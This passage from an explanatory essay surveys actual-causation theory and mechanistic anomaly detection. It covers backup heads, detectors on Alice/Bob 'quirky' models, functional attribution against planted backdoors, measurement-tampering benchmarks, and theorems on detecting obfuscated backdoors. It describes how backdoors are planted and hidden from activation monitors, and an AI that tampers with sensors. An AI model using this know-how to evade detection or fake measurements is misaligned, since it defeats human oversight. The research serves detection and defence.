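Kevin Wang and colleagues had already encountered this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, other heads copied it instead, and the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

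In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation (self-repair) in several families of language models, although it was usually partial. Some of this self-repair involved no backup head. These models rescale their activations just before the output, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others.

Redundancy in a network can be overdetermination or preemption. Suppose a model outputs "Mary" if its margin in favour of that name is above 0, and head N adds 2 to the margin. A second head, B, might add 2 whatever N does, which is overdetermination, or add 2 only when N adds nothing, which is preemption.

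| | Original margin | Margin without N | Margin without N, with B held at its original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always contributes | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B contributes only if N is silent | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first row shows overdetermination. Removing N doesn't change the word, but it halves the margin, so researchers who measure the margin can see that N contributed. To change the word, they have to remove both heads, which are a joint cause under the modified definition. The second row shows preemption. Removing N changes neither the word nor the margin, but if we also hold B at its original value of 0, the margin falls to 0, so N is a cause.

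This experiment is easy if we already know that B is the backup. If we don't, we could hold every later component at its original value and measure only what N adds directly to the output, but this would miss any component that affects the output through later ones. In general, we have to search for the right components to hold fixed, and we can include the final rescaling only if we treat it as a variable too. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so even if we ignore everything else in the model, each head has 2¹⁴³ (about 10⁴³) possible witnesses.

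### How hard is the search?

A witness is a short proof that one variable is a cause. Given the witness and the variable's alternative value, we can check the claim under the modified definition by running the model once. Problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs like this belong to a class called NP. The hardest of them are NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

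According to *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), deciding causation in models with binary variables is NP-complete under both the original and the modified definitions. For a joint cause, we also have to show that no smaller part of it passes the test, and a single witness can't show that. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) therefore place the modified definition in the class D₁ᴾ, which combines an NP question with a co-NP question.

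Deciding causation can be harder under the earlier definitions. When variables may take more than two values, the problem under the original definition is complete for a higher class, Σ₂ᴾ. Besides finding a witness, we then have to check that the outcome survives every way of returning other variables to their actual values. The updated definition is harder still. Even with binary variables, the problem is complete for D₂ᴾ, the class of problems that require a yes to one Σ₂ᴾ question and a no to another.

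These results describe the worst case, and deciding causality is much easier in some kinds of model. A fault tree is an engineer's diagram of how failures of parts combine into the failure of a whole system. *Actual causality in fault trees* proves that deciding causality in such trees takes polynomial time under the modified definition but remains NP-complete under the other two.

In a fault tree with only AND and OR gates, turning off one event can never turn on another. There can be no backup that starts only when the main route fails, so holding variables at their actual values never helps identify a cause. To test a set of candidate events, we can turn them all off, see whether the system still fails, and then check that it does still fail if any one of them is left on. This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, because a negative weight lets one unit suppress another.

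*Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) gives an older result for models whose variables form a tree ending in the outcome. Deciding whether one variable caused another takes polynomial time in these models if there are limits on the tree and on the number of values each variable can take. Such a tree has only one path from any variable to the outcome, but in most neural networks the number of paths multiplies from layer to layer because each unit feeds many units in the next layer.

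### Finding every cause

Woydt and colleagues find causes by working backwards from the outcome that did not happen. In the standby device example, the camera shows a diamond if the diamond is safe or the device shows its fake image (C = D ∨ T), and the device shows the image if it is armed and the diamond is gone (T = A ∧ ¬D). For C to be 0, both D and T must be 0. But when D is 0, T can be 0 only if the device is not armed or we hold T at 0 ourselves. The device was armed, so we hold T at 0. This identifies D as the cause and T as its witness without trying alternative values one by one.

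In this way, the algorithm works out which combinations of values are compatible with the outcome being absent. It then checks each possible set of variables to intervene on against those combinations. Woydt and colleagues prove that it finds all the causes under the modified definition and no false ones. They found it practical on random models with up to 15 binary variables, but in the worst case the computation it needs still grows exponentially.

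A few months earlier, *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applied the modified definition to the predictions of trained networks. The variables are yes-or-no features of the input, and the network only turns them into a number. The user has to supply a causal model of how the features affect one another.

The running example is a network that scores loan risk. One applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, and gets a score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more means high risk. Changing high expenses to low expenses brings the score down to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk result. Changing the cashflow alone doesn't bring the score below 0.5, because for this applicant it also creates an unsecured exposure. If we change the cashflow but hold the exposure at its actual value, "none",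 the applicant becomes low risk, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

To find all such causes, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes a set of features as the candidate cause, starting with single features, and flips them. It skips any set that contains a cause it has already found.
2. It leaves open, for each other feature, whether to hold that feature at its actual value or let it follow its equation.
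3. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output that cover all these possibilities at once.
4. If the outcome would persist everywhere within the bounds, it drops the whole group of possibilities. If the outcome would fail everywhere, it has found a witness.
5. If the bounds settle neither, it decides the treatment of one more feature, which splits the group in two, and repeats the calculation for each half.

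Each feature can be flipped, held or left alone, so n features give up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 features. Strobel and colleagues generated random causal models, trained a network on each, and allowed three minutes per run. Their algorithm finished every run with up to 28 features, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at 28. A third of the runs with 30 features timed out, as did all of those with 34. A brute-force search handled 20 features but not 22.

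They also compared it with the method from *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), which explores only the most promising candidates at each step and approximates the set of causes. That method was the fastest with up to 10 features, but it timed out on most runs with 14.

Of the runs the exact algorithm finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that stops at the first cause would usually miss others. Another 18.3% had none, because no permitted change moved the output far enough to count as a different outcome. When Strobel and colleagues limited the search to causes with at most eight features, the algorithm finished almost all runs with up to 38 features. But in their tests, that limit would have kept only 59.4% of the causes a full search found.

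They also tried the method on a network that flags households in a US food-assistance programme for a benefits check. It took a median of 4.6 seconds per household. Ignoring the causal links between features raised the median number of reported causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model.

The size of the network hardly affected the running time. With ten features, the algorithm took about as long for a network with 8,160 hidden units as for one with 96, because it passes bounds through the hidden units without treating them as possible causes. If each hidden unit were a variable, even the 96-unit network would have more than three times as many variables as the largest case the algorithm always finished.

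We can't learn which internal route a predictor used by finding causes among its inputs. In the five-lever vault, it would help to learn that lever 4 caused the camera's reading, because we know what lever 4 does. But a real predictor receives footage and action sequences that people can't follow, so even if we knew which parts of that input mattered, we couldn't tell whether the predictor represented the diamond as safe.

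### Sampling witnesses instead of searching for them

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* does not use the exact search. Its first example is a bank that checks credit only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without a check. Changing only her credit wouldn't get her the loan, and neither would changing only her gender, since she would then fail the check. But if we change her gender and hold fixed that she did not fail a check, she gets the loan. So her gender is an actual cause of the rejection, and her credit is not.

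The modified definition asks whether any witness reveals such a dependence. The new method, called probabilistic causal impact, asks how often a randomly chosen witness does:

1. The user supplies a causal model that can include chance, a list of suspected causes and a list of variables that may serve as witnesses.
2. The method draws some suspects to test and some witnesses to hold at their actual values.
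3. It simulates the outcome once with the suspects changed and once with the suspects set to their actual values.
4. The score rises if the outcome changes in the first simulation and falls if it changes in the second. The method averages this over many draws.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause. In ten checks on a synthetic model that included preemption and overdetermination, the scores matched the verdicts of actual causation. Exact enumeration ran out of time at 17 variables, while the sampling method reached somewhere between 73 and 145 within an hour. The introduction reports that sampling still attributed 85% of cases correctly at 89 variables, but a later summary puts the limit for that accuracy at about 60.

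It also works with continuous quantities. In a model of an epidemic, it assigned a lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks, while the but-for test couldn't distinguish between them. The largest application was a deployed model for valuing houses, with machine-learned parts trained on millions of data points. Here too, the variables were those of a causal model, not the units inside the deployed model's networks.

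The main danger is that sampling misses a rare witness. Suppose that N's contribution shows up only if we hold 20 particular backup components fixed, and that each draw holds each component fixed with probability 1/2. Only about one draw in a million will include all 20. According to the paper, sampling can take as much computation as enumeration in the worst case, but small witnesses are often enough.

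Users also choose how much weight each witness gets. The paper suggests choosing weights that give less responsibility to someone whose dropped match starts a fire only because it sets a passing squirrel's tail alight. That may work for assigning blame, but a detector is meant to find unusual routes, so it should not give them less weight.

### Productive actual causation in sparse models

Lee and Bareinboim's definition of productive actual causation requires both dependence and production. Their algorithm for it is fast when each variable has few direct causes. To check whether X caused Y, the algorithm goes through the paths from X to Y. On each path, it first checks whether every intermediate variable is itself a cause, and stores the answers for reuse. It then looks for a witness among the variables off the path that keep their values when X changes, ignoring any that can't influence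 something on the path. Finally, it checks that the alternative value of X would not have met the same conditions.

Suppose that there are n variables with at most d values each, that no variable has more than k direct causes, and that the longest path has L steps. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the running time is at most on the order of

n² · d^(c·k^L), for some constant c

If k and L stay fixed, this grows only with the square of n. They tested the algorithm on random models with up to 20 binary variables and a ten-second time limit. When no variable had more than three direct causes, the median time at 20 variables was under a second, while checkers for the modified definition and two others ran out of time beyond about 12 variables. The advantage shrank as the number of direct causes grew.

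The guarantee is of little use for a dense network. If a unit takes input from 100 others and the longest path has three steps, k^L is a million. The longest paths in the sparse test models had between 5 and 10 steps, so even for them k^L could be in the hundreds, far more than the 20 variables in the model. The algorithm did better in these tests than the theorem guarantees, but they don't show how it would do on a wide layer.

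Self-repair also creates a problem for the definition itself. A backup head that acts only when we silence the main one is like Billy when he holds back because Suzy throws. The main head copied the name, but it doesn't count as a cause under this definition unless the model contains a separate variable that makes the backup ready to act. It does count under the modified definition. Researchers who study backup heads therefore have to decide whether the main head should count before they choose an algorithm.

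### Working back from the output of a logic gate

Albantakis and colleagues designed their account for networks of simple elements, including artificial neurons, and it treats internal elements as possible causes. Giving every possible state of an element's inputs equal weight, they ask how much more likely the output makes a candidate cause:

strength = log₂ (probability of the candidate given the output / probability of the candidate beforehand)

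The candidate with the greatest strength is the actual cause. If a smaller part of it is equally strong, the smaller part wins.

Suppose a camera reports a diamond if the diamond is safe or lever 4 is on, and both are true. Three of the four possible input states produce the report, and the diamond is safe in two of them. The report therefore raises the probability of a safe diamond from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives the safe diamond a causal strength of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Lever 4 has the same strength. The pair also scores 0.415 bits, but it is excluded because each input alone scores as much. Albantakis and colleagues allow only one actual cause for each outcome, and they call the cause undetermined in a tie like this. For an AND gate with both inputs on, the pair scores 2 bits and each input only 1, so the pair is the cause.

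For the whole vault without its sensors, where Y = D ∨ (L4 ∧ L5), the same calculation gives:

| Input | Actual cause of Y = 1 | Strength in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, levers 4 and 5 off | The safe diamond | 0.678 |
| Diamond gone, levers 4 and 5 on | Levers 4 and 5 together | 0.678 |
| Diamond safe, levers 4 and 5 on | Undetermined between the safe diamond and the two levers together | 0.678 |

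In the last row, this account treats the two routes separately, instead of combining them into joint causes as the modified definition does, and shows that both were complete. This is more useful to a detector, even though it doesn't pick out one cause.

However, if we extended the method from direct causes to several steps at once, it would ignore the actual values of the intermediate elements, and those values distinguish the standby device from the recorded feed. Averaging over every state of the inputs also takes a lot of computation, since a unit with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ input states, including many that the network may never enter.

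Albantakis and colleagues prove a result that avoids the averaging for one simple kind of neuron, which weights all inputs equally and fires when at least k of them are on. The actual cause of its firing is a set of exactly k active inputs. If more than k are on, it is undetermined which of these sets is the cause. For a neuron that has 100 active inputs and needs only 50, there are about 10²⁹ such sets.

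## How well can normal and anomalous mechanisms be told apart?

Most working detectors compare some aspect of how a model processes a new input with how it processes trusted inputs, and flag the new input if the difference is too large. They don't search for causes. Such a detector may respond to an unfamiliar mechanism or only to an unfamiliar input. To check, experimenters need to know which mechanism was at work on each input, so they usually train a model to have two mechanisms.

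### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

In 2023 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built "quirky" language models that answer questions by one of two methods. The model should answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a fixed but unreliable rule if it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The two methods often agree. For example, the claim that 12 + 14 is 50 is false under both.

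Their first detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a detector could get a perfect AUROC just by checking whether the word "Alice" was in the prompt.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set had only easy questions and the first four Alice-like names. The test set had only hard questions and the other twelve names of each kind, so a detector that flagged every hard question could not separate normal cases from anomalous ones. In Mistral, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task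 except modular addition.

The detectors used three main kinds of features:

- Activations, taken from the running total that each layer of the model reads and adds to.
- Attributions, which estimate how far the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would shift if one attention head's activation were replaced, for example with its average.
- Probe shifts, which estimate how much such replacements would disturb a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

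A scoring rule then compared these features with their values on the trusted set. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x is from the trusted average μ, and gives less weight to directions in which the trusted points already vary a lot. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted points, the squared distance is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The local outlier factor instead checks whether a point is more isolated than its nearest trusted neighbours are. Both rules work "online", judging each input as it arrives. A third, called quantum entropy, works "offline". It also uses the whole unlabelled test set, and looks for directions in which that set varies more than the trusted one. The average AUROCs were:

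| Features and score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shifts, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Scores varied widely between tasks. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detectors reached 1.000 for both models. On judging whether a city's population was above a certain number, detectors averaged 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, no better than guessing. They did badly for both models on a set of science questions, where over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false". Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended such an extreme shift, but a detector based on resemblance can mistake this kind of harmless novelty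 for an anomaly.

### Did the detectors find the mechanism or the name?

If a model never learned to treat Bob differently, there is no second mechanism to find. Detectors scored close to chance or below it on the three tasks where Llama failed to learn the difference. They did just as badly on two tasks where Llama had learned it, so the low scores on the first three are little reassurance that the detectors work. On modular addition, Mistral's answers depended only weakly on the name, yet detectors averaged 0.878. They were probably responding to a difference between the names that had little effect on the answers.

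The attribution features come closest to a causal test, since they estimate how an intervention would change the answer. They were also the most useful on one task where activations failed, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In EleutherAI's earlier report on Mistral, the local outlier factor on attributions reached 0.925 on this task, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached only 0.568. However, these features cover one attention head at a time, so they have the same trouble with backups as the but-for test. The detector also only checks whether the pattern of effects resembles the trusted pattern, without using the features to decide what caused the answer.

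On questions where Alice and Bob agree, quantum entropy still reached 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama. This is the most encouraging result because it shows that a detector can sometimes distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answer.

It is less clear what happens inside the model on those questions. EleutherAI suggested that the model may work out both answers and choose between them at the end. In that case the name would be a switch between the two answers, so Lee and Bareinboim's definition would not count it as a cause of the answer.

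EleutherAI looked for such a switch by estimating the effect of swapping activations between prompts that differed only in the name. On several tasks, a link between the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 and 31 seemed to strongly affect whether the model behaved like Alice or like Bob. This approach is much closer to a search for causes, but it requires known examples of Bob, which a detector would not have. No prompt asked for both methods at once, so even if the model computed both answers, we have no reason to think that both contributed to its output.

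### Accounting for an output with trusted examples

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs by what happens to the outputs when the model's weights change. If the network recognises two photographs of airplanes by their wings, a small change that damages its wing detector should affect both. It should have less effect on a picture that the network calls an airplane because of a hidden trigger. Their method has four steps:

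1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted input and every test input.
2. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights, staying close to the trained values and keeping performance on a separate set of clean inputs good.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every input, which is how far the model has moved from its original answer.
4. Correlate the series of losses for a test input with the series for each trusted input, and combine the correlations into a score.

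If ℓ(x; w) is the loss on input x with weights w, the simplest score is the average

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

A low score means the trusted inputs don't account for the output. For images, averaging the scores within each class and taking the highest average often works better, because a normal image of an airplane only has to behave like other images of airplanes.

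The method is based on the theory that a backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour alone, so it should depend mostly on "flat" directions, along which the weights can change with little effect on how the network handles trusted inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights. They ranked directions by how strongly they affected the trusted loss. The top 208 directions held 90% of the gradient for clean inputs, but 1,605 were needed to hold the same share for backdoored inputs.

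Their main test used image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with planted triggers. They covered seven kinds of attack and four datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They report a defence effectiveness rating:

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The best online version of the method averaged 0.93, and the next best defence averaged 0.83. An offline version that could also compare test inputs with each other reached 0.97. The detectors' scores are somewhat too high, because each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest score, which a defender without labelled attacks could not do. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the method's advantage was smaller, with a score of 0.63 against 0.59.

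The results on language models were stronger. The researchers trained models to reply with a hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared, and compared their method with four detectors based on activations:

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
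| A biography that suggests a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide its activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row is less decisive than it looks, because that model was not trained to evade functional attribution. Its training penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector could separate. Someone who knew about functional attribution could try to make the model's loss on triggered inputs rise and fall with its losses on trusted inputs.

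The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on one of the quirky addition models. This test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' because it used only the two original names and kept the questions equally difficult.

### Does functional attribution test causation?

Functional attribution intervenes on the model, but it changes all the weights at once. It can show that two outputs depend on the same parts of the network without identifying which internal event caused either output. It also gives low scores to some inputs that are merely unfamiliar. In one experiment, Lyons Keenan and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a network that classifies animals and vehicles, and counted it as a success that the photographs formed a separate group. For ARC's purposes, separating them could be a false alarm, like flagging Xu's model for adding unusually large numbers.

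Detection also depends on what the trusted set contains. When 5% of it contained the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on one high-end chip. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second, though on the smaller Gemma model.

None of the backdoor experiments includes an input on which both mechanisms lead to the same output. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, every trigger makes the network answer "airplane". The evaluation left out triggered images of real airplanes, so it used 5,000 clean images and 4,500 triggered ones. In the language model experiments, the hostile sentence is never an appropriate response to an ordinary prompt.

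A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests what an airplane with a trigger might do to the score. Suppose the network's margin in favour of "airplane" is A + B, where A comes from the airplane and B from the trigger. The random changes to the weights make A and B vary independently and by equal amounts, and the loss on trusted airplanes depends only on A. The correlations with the trusted airplanes are then:

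| Input | What varies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, no trigger | A | 1 |
| Airplane, with a backup that stays off | A | 1 |
| Airplane and trigger, both contributing | A + B | 1/√2, about 0.71 |
| Airplane and trigger, with the trigger blocking A | B | 0 |
| Trigger, no airplane | B | 0 |

On these assumptions, the method treats the standby device as normal and the recorded feed as anomalous, as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition does. When both routes contribute, the result depends on the threshold. The output passes at 0.5, as it does if we require only some actual cause to be on the normal route, and fails at 0.9, as it does if we require every actual cause to be on that route. But if B varied twice as much as A, the correlation would be about 0.45, and the output would fail at either threshold. The result would then depend on how sensitive each route is to changes in the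 weights, which has no obvious connection to what caused the output.

### The test that is missing

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) provides the inputs needed for a proper test. They are short generated Python programs in which a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each carry out a few actions, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the printed description show a diamond. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to turn it into a detector that separates real diamonds from faked ones, using correct labels only for a trusted subset of the programs.

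Three other datasets used stories about an AI with a profit target, rewritten passages of text, and programs that may pass their tests without being correct. Several techniques beat simple baselines on the first three datasets, but none did much better on the last. One of the best techniques trained a probe to distinguish trusted examples from those whose measurements disagreed. It relies on failed tampering having something in common with successful tampering, as does ARC's later proposal to delete parts of a plan.

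In half of the generated programs, the diamond was present and every measurement was positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. The researchers kept these programs for training and excluded them from the evaluation. They reasoned that a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering could both remove the incentive to tamper, so either verdict on these programs was acceptable. Excluding them makes sense for that purpose, but it leaves the evaluation without the cases on which definitions of the normal reason disagree.

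Later in 2023, the same researchers recast the problem in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, in the hope that the strong model will be more accurate than those labels. This framing emphasizes judging correctly whether the diamond is there, which a detector can do without finding out what produced the measurements.

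The missing test could start from the excluded programs. In these, a measurement that would stay the same if the diamond were gone may involve an active fake, an idle backup or a blocked live signal. Since the programs can be run, experimenters could delete the diamond, delete the tampering, hold intermediate values fixed and rerun each program to see which case it is. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a similar idea for ordinary datasets. It treats measurement errors and changes in mechanism as different interventions on a causal graph, so an analyst can infer which of them produced an outlier.

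Labelling the programs isn't enough, because the predictor may take shortcuts. It might detect the code that overwrites the description without computing whether the diamond is still there. To check that both routes are complete inside the predictor, the experimenters would also have to intervene on it, for example by copying in its representation of the vault from a run without a diamond. They could then report a detector's scores separately for each case, along with its scores on new but honest defences. A simpler start would be to put the trigger on the 500 or so airplane images that the CIFAR-10 experiment left out.

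### A composite number that passes for another reason

Better experiments might lead to better detectors, but there may be mechanisms that no fast detector can tell apart. Christiano's best illustration of this possibility, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a smaller number a, compute aⁿ, divide by n and check whether the remainder is a. A prime always passes. Most composite numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

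The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. So a² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ on division by 11 and a¹⁶ on division by 17. And 560 happens to be a multiple of all three exponents:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a, and multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If a prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. Since 3, 11 and 17 are different primes, a⁵⁶¹ and a also leave the same remainder when divided by 561, so 561 passes the test.

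If n is a prime or a Carmichael number, then p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. When n is prime, this is trivial, because p is n. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, it holds because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

In Christiano's analogy, the test is a sensor, a prime is a happy human in front of the camera, and a Carmichael number is sensor tampering. Random numbers that pass the test are almost always prime, so someone might treat passing as the meaning of "prime". This works until a search adds another requirement that primes rarely meet. For example, the smallest number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a is 561, a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans whose predicted results look good may find one that tampers with the sensor when honest plans are hard to find.

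Better tests can separate the two cases, and one of them uses numbers that the Fermat test may already have computed. A standard way to calculate 2⁵⁶¹ is by repeated squaring, with an extra factor of 2 where needed. The last few steps are:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 2 |

The final remainder is 2, so 561 passes. But 67² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, which could not happen if 561 were prime. A prime that divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 must divide 66 or 68, and 561 divides neither. The Rabin–Miller test checks for numbers like 67. The computation therefore contained evidence that 561 is not prime, but only someone who knew this fact about primes would have looked for it.

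Theories of actual causation address a different difficulty. If a causal model had the variables "n is prime" and "n is a Carmichael number", we could use any of the definitions to determine which of them accounted for a pass, but the computation contains only squares and remainders.

### The distinguishability conjecture

ARC's main hope was that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be efficiently distinguished. A counterexample would be a function that outputs 1 for two clearly different reasons, with no known efficient way to tell which applies to a given input. Christiano knew of none. Even the Fermat test isn't one, since good primality tests exist. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

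He doubted the conjecture partly because it covers every possible circuit, and so would have consequences for number theory and many other fields. Not having found a counterexample is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. He was also unsure that anyone could find the distinguishing test automatically. People knew the Fermat test long before they had a good way to rule out Carmichael numbers, and a training process might likewise find a predictor without finding the test that separates its mechanisms. ARC would like a recipe that turns the Fermat test into one that rules out Carmichael numbers, by adding less information than the Fermat test itself contains.

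If the conjecture is false, other approaches to alignment face the same problem. Rewarding a model for honest answers doesn't help if it cannot learn to recognise tampering, and understanding its circuits doesn't help if no efficient test for tampering exists. Christiano was wary of replying that such a predictor doesn't "know" about the tampering, since an AI could still disempower people without knowing it.

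He sketched three alternatives to an efficient test, though he thought all three were harder to rely on. Engineers could try to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the real task. They could make accidental tampering so unlikely that only a system trying to tamper would succeed, and then look for signs of trying. Or they could define what it means for an AI to know what is going on and check that their AI does.

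### When can a defender detect a backdoor?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, prove theorems about a related problem that is easier to define. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker picks a function f from some class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
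3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can see the whole function, not just its outputs. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles.

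With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof gives a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If d is a billion, the same formula guarantees 99% only when the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion.

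Rarer backdoors are easier to detect. The defender learns the function from a small random sample, predicts its output on the suspicious input, and repeats this with many new samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender rejects the input. A rare backdoor seldom appears in the samples, so the predictions follow the original function. This strategy tests only whether the output resembles the function's usual behavior, without examining how the function computed it.

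The defender's strategy can take exponential time, but if a class of functions is efficiently learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, the defender can use a fast learning algorithm instead. Christiano and colleagues also construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in a model where every program can consult a shared random function.

For general circuits, fast defence is impossible under two standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker then removes the part of the key that covers the trigger, hard-codes the opposite output for that input, and scrambles the circuit so that nobody can efficiently work out how it was built. Any fast defender who did noticeably better than guessing could break one of the assumptions.

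The unscrambled circuit clearly has two mechanisms, a calculation and a stored answer, and checking whether the input is x* tells them apart. But the defender cannot efficiently find x* in the scrambled circuit. As with the Fermat test, a distinguishing test can exist even when someone who has only the circuit cannot efficiently find it.

The theorem therefore rules out a fast detector that works on every circuit from its description alone, but there could still be one for the networks that training produces. The researchers think that training is unlikely to produce this construction, although trained networks may well be obscure in less formal ways. Developers also have more information than the defender in the game, because they have the training data and can watch the whole training process. Access to the original key would make the trigger in the scrambled circuit easy to detect.

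One positive result, for decision trees, uses the mechanism directly. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect a backdoor just by counting the tests, since a change that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long path. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, the proof's rule for 99% confidence is to reject any input that reaches its leaf after 17 or more different tests, provided the backdoor affects fewer than one input in ten billion. This check takes about as long as running the tree once.

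Looking at each part of a circuit separately can fail, however. Thomas Read found a family of examples whose smallest interesting member has four inputs. The original function is x₃ ∧ x₄, and the backdoored one is equivalent to

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)

The two disagree only when the first three inputs are 1 and the last is 0. In longer versions they disagree extremely rarely, but Read arranges the gates so that each gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. No gate behaves unusually when the trigger arrives, so a detector that checked gates one by one would miss it.

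The theorems also don't cover the input to Read's formula where all four variables are 1. Both halves of the formula are true on that input, so the normal and the anomalous route are both complete. The original function also outputs 1 there, so this input can't be a trigger in the game, which counts an input as a trigger only if the backdoor changes the output.
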